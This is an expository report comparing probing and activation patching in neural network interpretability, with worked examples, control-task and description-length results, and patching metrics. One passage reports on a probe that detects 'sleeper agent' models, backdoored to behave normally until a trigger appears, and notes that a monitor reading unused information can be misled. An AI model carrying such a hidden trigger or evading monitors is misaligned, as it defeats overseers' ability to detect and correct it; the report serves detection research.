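# Probing versus activation patching: sorting a network's activations by what they predict and by what they cause

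## Activations, prediction and intervention

Probing and activation patching are two methods for studying a trained neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes between input and output. Probing gives evidence about what the activations predict. Researchers keep the network fixed and train a small classifier to predict a label from its activations, such as whether a sentence is about the past. Activation patching gives evidence about what the activations cause. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and observe the effect on the output. For example, using prompts from *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, they can copy activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris.

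Probing and patching sometimes support the same conclusion. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes 2024 work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. A linear probe could recover the best move several turns ahead from the engine's internal state, and patching indicated that the engine's move depended on that information in certain board positions. In other networks, the information is present but the output does not depend on it.

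### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a transformer processes a single token. The model first converts the token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which contains general information about the token regardless of the words around it. It then adds information about the token's position in the sequence. Each layer of the network updates the list in turn, and the model converts the final list into a score for each possible next token and the scores into probabilities.

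Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and there is one for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers so far have added. Each layer has two parts, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its effect as an addition, which in words comes to:

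state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list at each position separately, while attention carries information from one position to another. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, the word "bank" might suggest a financial institution until attention brings in information from nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish", and the list at "bank" comes to represent a riverbank.

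An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head handles only a small part of what a position holds, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream persists unless another layer deletes it. Information can therefore remain at a position where no later component uses it.

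A *site* is a chosen place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The *activation* at a site is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that the site holds for a given input. Below, A stands for a site, a for one activation there, and Y for the output, which may be the predicted next token or any quantity computed from the final scores.

A trained network is ordinarily deterministic, so the same text always produces the same activations and next-token probabilities. In this report, the probability of an output given an activation reflects uncertainty about which text the network is processing. Many texts are possible, and some occur more often than others.

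### Observing the needle and moving it

A barometer predicts the weather well, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) uses this example to distinguish two probabilities. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm when the needle is observed to be low. P(storm | do(needle = low)) is the probability of a storm when somebody sets the needle low. The "do" notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, indicates that a value is set rather than observed.

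The two quantities differ because the needle and the storm have a common cause, or *confounder*. Low atmospheric pressure lowers the needle and also brings on the storm, so a low reading is evidence that a storm is coming. Moving the needle by hand breaks its link to the pressure, and the reading no longer predicts the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that if the experimenter sets the needle to match the pressure, its correlation with storms survives even though it has no influence on them. A proper experiment would therefore set the needle with a randomising device.

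Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the outcome in question. A barometer's needle predicts a storm without causing it, but Chalupka and colleagues note that seeing a low reading may well cause a person to pack an umbrella.

A neural network resembles a system of equations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates intervention on such a system with a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas level at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention that sets the flame to 1 replaces the flame's equation with the constant 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3. If we had instead observed a flame of 1 on an untouched grill,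 we could have concluded that the gas level was 1. We can therefore infer a variable's causes by observing it, but intervening on it changes only its effects.

Activation patching is an intervention. It replaces the equation that normally produces the activation at a site with a stored value, then recomputes everything downstream.

### Two ways of grouping activations

We can make the difference between predicting and causing exact by using it to sort activations into groups. An *equivalence relation*, written ~, is a relation with three properties: everything is equivalent to itself; if a ~ b then b ~ a; and if a ~ b and b ~ c then a ~ c. For example, "has the same suit as" is an equivalence relation on playing cards. Any equivalence relation divides a set into non-overlapping groups that together cover the whole set. This division is called a *partition*, and each group is called a *class*.

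Sorting a deck of cards by suit gives four classes. Merging hearts with diamonds and clubs with spades gives two, which are the colours. One partition is a *coarsening* of another if merging the other's classes is enough to produce it, so colour is a coarsening of suit. Rank is not, because sorting by rank splits every suit. Every partition is trivially a coarsening of itself.

Following Chalupka and colleagues, two relations on the activations at a site A give the two partitions that this report compares.

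- **Observational partition:** a ~ a′ if and only if P(Y | A=a) = P(Y | A=a′). Two activations are in the same class when observing either one leaves the output with the same probabilities.
- **Causal partition:** a ~ a′ if and only if P(Y | do(A=a)) = P(Y | do(A=a′)). Two activations are in the same class when putting in either one by intervention leaves the output with the same probabilities.

"The same probabilities" means the same probability for every possible output, not just the same average or the same most likely answer. The original definitions concern images and a yes-or-no behaviour they influence, with a separate symbol for changing the pixels. But Chalupka and colleagues say the framework applies to any collection of small variables that one can manipulate, and list high-dimensional neural recordings as an example. Activations fit that description well because a researcher can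 overwrite them at will.

A pair of formulas locates the difference between the two partitions. Let B stand for whatever reaches the output without passing through A. Then

P(Y | A=a) = Σ_b P(Y | A=a, B=b) · P(B=b | A=a)

P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_b P(Y | A=a, B=b) · P(B=b)

where Σ_b means a sum over all values b that B can take, and P(Y | A=a, B=b) is what the network's own equations yield for that pair, even if no input ever produces the pair. Only the last factor changes. Under observation, the activation at A is evidence about what is going on at B, and that evidence enters the prediction. Under intervention, B keeps the frequencies it has anyway.

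Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a constructed case. Two hidden coins determine what appears in an image. Heads on the first adds a vertical bar, and heads on the second adds a horizontal one. A horizontal bar in the image makes some behaviour more likely. Heads on the first coin also makes it more likely, but not through the image. Vertical bars therefore predict the behaviour as strongly as horizontal bars do. But painting a vertical bar into an image does not change the coin, so it does not change the behaviour. The vertical bar is a *spurious correlate*, a feature that predicts the outcome but does not affect it.

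### The sum network

The same thing can happen in a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is two independent bits, u and v, with P(u=1) = 0.5 and P(v=1) = 0.3. Site A stores both bits, so its activation is the pair (u,v). Site B, at another position, stores v alone. The output is

Y = 2u + v

and the network takes u from A and v from B. The copy of v at A goes nowhere. This is an artificial arrangement, but nothing in it is foreign to a transformer, where one head can fetch u from the first position, a second head can fetch v from the other, and the extra copy stays in the residual stream because no layer removes it.

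Suppose we observe that A holds (1,1). On an ordinary run, A and B both get v from the same input, so B must also hold 1 and Y must be 3. Each of A's other activations also predicts Y with certainty, and each predicts a different value.

Now suppose the same person puts (1,1) into A while the network runs on u=0, v=0. The output calculation takes u=1 from A and v=0 from B, so Y is 2. Y would also be 2 if the patch were (1,0). B holds 1 for 30 per cent of inputs, whatever the patch contains, which gives the last column of the table.

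| Activation (u,v) at A | Share of inputs | Y when one observes it | Y when one puts it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 with probability 0.7, 1 with probability 0.3 |
| (0,1) | 0.15 | 1 | 0 with probability 0.7, 1 with probability 0.3 |
| (1,0) | 0.35 | 2 | 2 with probability 0.7, 3 with probability 0.3 |
| (1,1) | 0.15 | 3 | 2 with probability 0.7, 3 with probability 0.3 |

The observational partition has four classes of one activation each. The causal partition has two classes, {(0,0), (0,1)} and {(1,0), (1,1)}, which differ only in the value of u. Merging the first two observational classes, and the last two, produces the causal partition, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. The probability 0.3 affects the odds in the last column, but any other probability strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same two causal classes.

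In this network v corresponds to the atmospheric pressure, since it sets the copy at A and also affects the output through B. The copy at A corresponds to the needle. Chalupka and colleagues define the spurious correlate as the variable that distinguishes the observational classes within a single causal class, which here is the copy of v. Site A as a whole is still a cause of the output, because the network takes u from it. An activation can be partly a cause and partly a spurious correlate, and a patch that replaces the whole activation changes both parts.

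Someone who mistakes a result about prediction for a result about cause will expect the wrong things to happen when the network is changed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) states that a high probe score shows that information is present in a representation, not that the network uses it. In the sum network, a probe at A could recover v perfectly, but an engineer who erased v from A to make the output insensitive to it would leave Y unchanged. Chalupka and colleagues warn that a predictor can be highly accurate on observed data and completely inaccurate about the effect of a manipulation. The mistake matters more when the label is something like deception. Barez and colleagues write that a probe can detect deceptive reasoning but that researchers still need targeted interventions to check whether the detection is a false alarm. A spurious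 correlate may be good enough for someone who only wants a forecast and can count on the network running undisturbed. It is no longer good enough once anything alters the other route. If someone changes v from 1 to 0 at B, the output drops by one, but a monitor at A still reports v=1.

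## How a probe sorts activations

To build a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on many texts and records the activation at one site each time. Each activation gets a label, such as the part of speech of the word at that position. The researcher sets some of the labelled activations aside, fits a classifier to the rest, and checks how often the classifier predicts the right label for the ones set aside.

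Site A in the sum network has only four possible activations, so we could tabulate which outputs go with each. A language model's activations contain so many numbers that two different texts practically never produce the same activation. A probe therefore uses a classifier instead of a table, and the classifier has to generalise from the activations in its training data to similar ones.

The simplest common choice is a *linear probe*. For an activation a, it computes a score for each label:

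score = w·a + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as a, b is a constant, and w·a means multiplying each number in a by its weight and adding the results. Each label has its own w and b. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights to make the *cross-entropy* small. This is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The value of −log₂ q is 0 bits when q is 1, 1 bit when q is 1/2, and 3 bits when q is 1/8. An *MLP probe* passes the activation through one or more hidden layers before it computes the scores, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

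The activations used to test a probe must be independent of those used to fit it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed language models at every token of the reasoning that the models wrote before answering a question. Activations from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated, and a random split would have put some of them in the fitting set and others in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe fitted to the other four.

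We can sort activations by a probe's predictions. Two activations go in the same group if the probe predicts the same label for both or, more strictly, if it gives every label the same probability for both. If the probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.95 for one activation and 0.55 for another, it predicts "noun" for both, so they share a group under the looser rule but not the stricter one. The observational partition corresponds to the stricter rule, because its definition compares probabilities.

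### Input labels, answer labels and output labels

The meaning of the groups depends on the label. An *input label* records a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech. An *answer label* records the correct answer to a question, regardless of the network's output. An *output label* records the network's output.

The sum network shows how much these can differ. Suppose its designers wanted it to count the ones in its input, so the correct answer is u+v, but after training it computes 2u+v.

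| Activation (u,v) at A | Input label: v | Answer label: u+v | Output label: 2u+v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A perfect probe for v forms two groups, each containing activations from both causal classes. A perfect probe for the correct answer puts (0,1) and (1,0) together, although the network outputs 1 for one of them and 2 for the other. Only the probe for the network's output produces the four classes of the observational partition.

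Even with output labels, a real probe only approximates that partition. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum when the probe's probabilities equal the true ones, P(Y | A=a). A sufficiently flexible probe with unlimited data would therefore give two activations identical probabilities exactly when they belong to the same observational class. A real probe has a limited form and a finite training set, so it can merge activations from different classes and separate activations from the same class. The label may also record only part of the output, such as whether a model refuses a request. The ideal probe then yields a coarsening of the observational partition for the full output.

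Published probes use all these labels, sometimes in combination. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite 2025 work by Orgad and colleagues in which probes may reveal the correct answer while the model generates a wrong one. The answer label and the output label then disagree, so a probe that predicts the correct answer well is a bad guide to what the model will do. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the text. To build it, MacDiarmid and colleagues used short dialogues in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation on the "no" dialogues from the average on the "yes" dialogues. "Yes" and "no" are input labels here, since they describe the text. They then tested the probe against the model's own triggered behaviour, which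 is an output label, and it reached an AUROC above 99 per cent. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50 per cent is guessing.

### The groups a linear probe can form

For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe needs only one score, w·a + b, and predicts "yes" when that score is above zero. The boundary is a straight line if the activation has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. With more labels, the boundary between any two of them is still flat. So if two activations get the same label, every point on the straight line between them gets that label too.

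There are therefore some groupings that a linear probe cannot sort activations into. Suppose it has to predict whether the sum network's output is one of the two middle values, 1 or 2. The answer is yes for (0,1) and (1,0) and no for (0,0) and (1,1). These four activations are the corners of a square, with matching labels diagonally opposite. The centre, (0.5, 0.5), is halfway between the two "yes" corners and also halfway between the two "no" corners, so a linear probe that got all four right would have to give the centre both labels. At best, it gets one corner wrong. If that corner is one of the two that each occur for 15 per cent of inputs, the probe's accuracy is 85 per cent.

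An MLP probe can classify all four corners correctly. So can a linear probe with four labels, one for each value of the output, because each corner can then have its own region. The information is fully present at A, so the 85 per cent reflects a mismatch between the label and the probe's shape. Barez and colleagues likewise note that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it.

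A linear probe also ignores most of the directions in which an activation can vary. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and 45 labels give at most 44 independent differences. If the activation has 1,024 numbers, there are at least 980 independent directions along which the probe's probabilities never change. The probe groups together activations that differ only along those directions, even if later layers process them differently.

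MLP probes remove these limits but can be too flexible. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1989 result that an MLP with a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded region if the layer is large enough. If a probe can form almost any grouping, its accuracy may reflect that flexibility more than anything about the activations.

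### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much of the accuracy comes from the probe. The test relies on the distinction between word types and word tokens. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice.

They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads a sentence in both directions with recurrent networks. Their 39,832 training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with grammatical annotation. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the *control task*, they drew a tag at random for each word type, with roughly the odds that each tag has in the real data, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs,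 it was labeled an adverb in every sentence.

Grammar doesn't help predict the random labels in a control task. The probe has to identify the word from its activation, then look up that word's label in what amounts to a table stored in its weights. If a word never occurred in the training sentences, the probe can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, so a selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

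They did the same for a harder task, dependency edge prediction, which means finding the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "the cat sleeps", "cat" depends on "sleeps". The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which multiplies the activations at two positions by a table of weights to score how well the two words match. MLP-1 and MLP-2 in the table below have one and two hidden layers, with 1,000 units per layer by default. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

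| Task and probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Dependency, MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

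On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and MLP-1 are almost equally accurate, but MLP-1 scores 21.6 points higher on the random tags. On dependencies, MLP-1 learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar. The linear probe also got 71.2 per cent of the random tags right, so even a simple probe can memorise.

The last column shows the results when Hewitt and Liang chose the settings by selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer of MLP-1 from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on part of speech by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, helped on dependencies. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, randomly switches off some of the numbers during training. With MLP-2, it lowered selectivity on part of speech from 4.2 to 3.4.

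The two types of probe also made different mistakes. MLP-1 was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP picked up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately and combined them itself. If they are right, the category "plural name" in those cases came from the probe.

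Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. Earlier studies had found that part of speech was slightly easier to predict from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but its selectivity was lower there, at 26.0 against 31.4. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings gave 96.3 per cent accuracy but a selectivity of only 20.6. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it as a shortcut to part of speech. If so, the 0.6-point advantage in accuracy is not evidence that the first layer represents grammar better.

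Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probing result depends on both the probe and the representation, and that researchers should report selectivity alongside accuracy. Alain and Bengio had earlier compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They don't claim that the most selective probe is always the right one. On dependencies, the MLPs were still the more accurate probes after tuning, or close to it, which suggests that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

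### What the random labels measure

A control task works as a test of the probe only if success on it comes from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this with the 12-layer version of GPT-2. Their method uses the network as its own probe. They write the sentence and the word in question as a text, and GPT-2 predicts the label as the next token. Only a prefix, a series of 200 vectors in front of the text, is trained. They compared this method with a linear probe and an MLP probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. Always guessing the most frequent tag would score 12.58 per cent on the real labels and 6.58 per cent on the control labels.

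| Probe | Real labels, trained GPT-2 | Control labels, trained GPT-2 | Real labels, random GPT-2 | Control labels, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The results for prompting appear to conflict. On the random network it barely beat guessing, so it seems to learn very little by itself. Yet on the trained network it had the highest control-task accuracy of the three probes, 74.48 per cent, and the lowest selectivity, 19.80. Replacing the trained network with a random one lowered control accuracy for all three probes, and by 67 points for prompting, which would not happen if control accuracy came from the probe alone. Li and colleagues infer that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe's expressiveness.

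Only the trained part of the probe can store the table of random tags, but the probe must use the activation to identify which word to look up. A high control score can therefore mean that the probe stores a large table, that it is good at identifying words, or both. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers depends on the same fact, because the probe's form stayed the same while control accuracy changed with the layer.

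This is a limited problem for ordinary probing, because both of Li and colleagues' tests rank the linear probe as less able than the MLP to learn the task by itself. Only prompting changes rank between the tests, and it differs from the other two methods because its prefix affects the computation inside the network. Li and colleagues also acknowledge some risk that a trained prefix learns the task.

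### Does an activation contain anything new?

Pimentel and colleagues object to something more basic, the idea that we should limit a probe's power at all. They treat probing as an estimate of *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. With T for the label and R for the activation:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to state it without other information. H(T|R) is the average number still needed once the activation is known. In their English data, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. After training a probe on BERT, a transformer language model, they estimated that 0.23 bits remained.

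We can't compute H(T|R) directly because we don't know the true probabilities, but a probe's cross-entropy is never below it. The gap between them measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. H(T) minus the probe's cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They reject the distinction between an activation that encodes the structure and a probe that has merely learned the task, arguing that a probe can learn the task only from information that the activation holds.

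Their theorem goes further and shows that the activations hold exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences give the same activations. The activations can't hold more, because the network computes them from the sentence alone and processing can't add information about the label. They can't hold less, because if each sentence has its own activations, we can in principle recover the sentence from them. The assumption that activations are unique is mild, for the same reason that counting was impossible above. The argument doesn't depend on how well the network performs, so it also applies to a network with random parameters. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every network that meets the assumption, and would tell us only about language.

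Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A control task gives each word a single fixed tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table that guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of how people learn words.

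Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information as any fixed vector for the same word. But BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of the languages, and in Turkish the estimate from BERT was 0.13 bits worse. The researchers attribute results that the theory rules out, such as the Turkish one, to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a limited training set. Information can be present but hard to extract, and they recommend that future work define *ease of extraction* precisely.

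### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed a measure of that kind a month earlier. In its setup, Alice has a list of activations with their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same probe, each label would take −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to that label, which is the cross-entropy again. Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the message also needs bits to convey it. The total is the *description length*, and it is small only if a probe that takes few bits to describe predicts the labels well.

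Voita and Titov compute the description length in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels. Weights take fewer bits when their exact values don't matter, so a probe that needs only a few precise weights can be sent in few bits. With the online code, Alice sends only labels. She sends the first 0.1 per cent without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, and she uses it to send the next batch in fewer bits. They retrain on everything sent so far after each batch, until Bob has all the labels. If a few examples are enough for the probe to learn the pattern, most of the labels take few bits to send.

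They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer MLP probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, which do not depend on context, the probe scored 93.7 per cent on the real tags and 96.3 per cent on the random ones. The variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, so the random tags were harder to extract despite the higher accuracy. On the first contextual layer, it needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The fitting method also removed unnecessary units from the probe. For this layer, the probe kept 55 and 35 units in its hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

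Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten settings of the probe on the word embeddings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. When they changed only the random seed, the ranking of ELMo's first two layers by accuracy sometimes flipped, while the ranking by description length stayed the same. Description length still depends on which type of probe Alice and Bob agree to use, but it doesn't require a search for the right settings. Researchers still use it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes in explaining its own description-length probe.

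Description length answers the objection about information by measuring how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much there is. An activation and its sentence may hold equal information about grammar, but a probe may need far fewer bits to extract it from the activation. This difference reflects the network, because training put the information in a more convenient form. That form is convenient for a probe, however, and the network's later layers may not use the same information.

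### Control labels for a chain of reasoning

The random labels have to match the shortcut a probe might take. For part of speech, the shortcut is word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas faced a different shortcut when they studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer.

They ran two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. For each question they recorded the activation at every token of the written reasoning. They then put each activation into a second run, in which the model answered the same question directly. They labelled the activation "recovering" if that answer was right and "failed" otherwise. The label records the result of an intervention in another run, so it is not an input label, an answer label or an ordinary output label. On average 17 per cent of LLaMA's activations and 28 per cent of Qwen's were recovering.

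They trained a linear probe for each task on equal numbers of recovering and failed activations, then tested it on unseen questions with the natural proportions of each. The average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might detect how far along the reasoning is and predict the usual success rate at that point. They used two control tasks to test for this.

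- **Origin control:** every activation at a given position in the reasoning gets the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting the position.
- **Within-position control:** the real labels are shuffled among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. A probe can do better than chance only by predicting that rate.

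On the origin control, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so position is partly readable from the activations. On the within-position control, they averaged 0.552 and 0.532. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, was 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen on the origin control, and 0.284 and 0.263 on the within-position control. All 50 probes had positive selectivity on the within-position control. The weakest probe, for Qwen on a causal judgement task, had an AUROC of 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

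The within-position control is the more informative of the two because it lets a probe use position, the suspected shortcut, and nothing else. The probes outperform this control, so recovering and failed activations differ in some way besides their position. This doesn't show that the difference made the patches succeed, and Mehrafarin and Konstas test interventions on the activations separately.

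A control task can therefore help show whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's capacity to memorise, as long as the random labels match the likely shortcut and we remember that the activations affect the control score too. It can't show whether the network uses the information. Selectivity for an input label such as part of speech depends only on the activations, the labels and the probe, so deleting every later layer of the network wouldn't change it. With output labels, the later layers affect selectivity only through the labels they produce. In the sum network, a probe for the output at A can still use the copy of v that the network ignores. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change the activation by removing a property from it, as in amnesic probing, pushing it along the probe's direction, or replacing it with the activation from another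 input.

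## How activation patching sorts activations

Replacing an activation takes three runs of the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates them with the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts that *PatchLens* also uses. In the *source run*, the network processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves the activation at the chosen site. In the *base run*, the network processes the Colosseum prompt and produces its unpatched output. The *patched run* repeats the base run, but the researcher overwrites the activation at the site with the saved one, called the *donor*. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the changed input.

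Suppose the site is the residual stream after layer 10, at the last token of the landmark's name. Every other position at layer 10 keeps its value from the base run. From layer 11 on, attention heads at later positions can attend to the donor activation, so those positions can change too. Earlier positions stay the same because each position in a next-token prediction model attends only to itself and the positions before it. The output therefore depends on a donor activation from one text and the context from another.

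The source prompt determines what a patch can reveal. An activation on "The Colosseum is in" may reflect the landmark, the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching one in from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language. They advise starting with large sites such as the residual stream, moving to smaller ones such as single heads, and finishing with path patching, which lets a patch affect only one later component.

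### Measuring the effect

A token's *logit* is the final score a language model gives it. Zhang and Nanda compare three ways of measuring how far a patch moves the base run's output towards the source run's.

- **Probability:** P(Paris) in the patched run minus P(Paris) in the base run.
- **Logit difference:** LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). The effect is (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base), so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete shift to the source run's value. If LD is −4 in the base run, 6 in the source run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.
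- **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:** D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over all tokens y. It is zero only when P and Q give every token the same probability. The effect is the base run's divergence from the source run minus the patched run's.

These measures can disagree. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 27 to 73 per cent in one context and from 0.2 to 1.5 per cent in another. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified two attention heads that lower the right name's score. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Zhang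 and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for these heads meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they measured the logit difference instead, they detected both.

The logit difference can also mislead. It rises if a patch damages the network and makes all its scores nearly equal, because the wrong answer no longer scores much higher than the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust it most when measures disagree, but they recommend computing several and checking the individual logits.

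The natural way to compare two donors for the causal partition is to patch each into the same context and measure the divergence between the resulting outputs. Each donor's distance from the source run isn't enough, because one donor could shift the answer to Berlin and another to Madrid by the same amount. Any measure computed from the output can group donors that have different effects, but it can't separate donors that give identical outputs in every context. Accuracy groups the most donors together because it ignores every change that leaves the top answer in place.

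### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers sometimes replace an activation without using a donor from a chosen source prompt. *Zero ablation* overwrites the activation with zeros. *Mean ablation* overwrites it with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Resample ablation* is a patch whose donor comes from another input, which the researcher may draw at random. These methods give different results at site A of the sum network, whose output is Y = 2u + v. The activation there is (u, v), and the network uses only u from it.

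| Replacement at A | Numbers put in | Y if B holds 0 | Y if B holds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the input (1,1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | (0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 2 |
| Resample ablation | those of a random input | 0 or 2, equally often | 1 or 3, equally often |

The zeros are a real activation in the sum network, but a language model's residual stream is practically never all zeros. The average, (0.5, 0.3), never occurs in the sum network. It makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, which matches neither causal class. Mean ablation therefore shows that site A matters, but not which real activations belong to the same causal class.

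The base prompt can be artificial too. A method from 2022 corrupts a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, usually with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the tokens for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. In GPT-2 small, heads that copy the right name normally gave it 0.58 of their attention. Under noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Patching in clean activations for an earlier group of heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching the MLPs was two to five times as large with noise as with token replacement.

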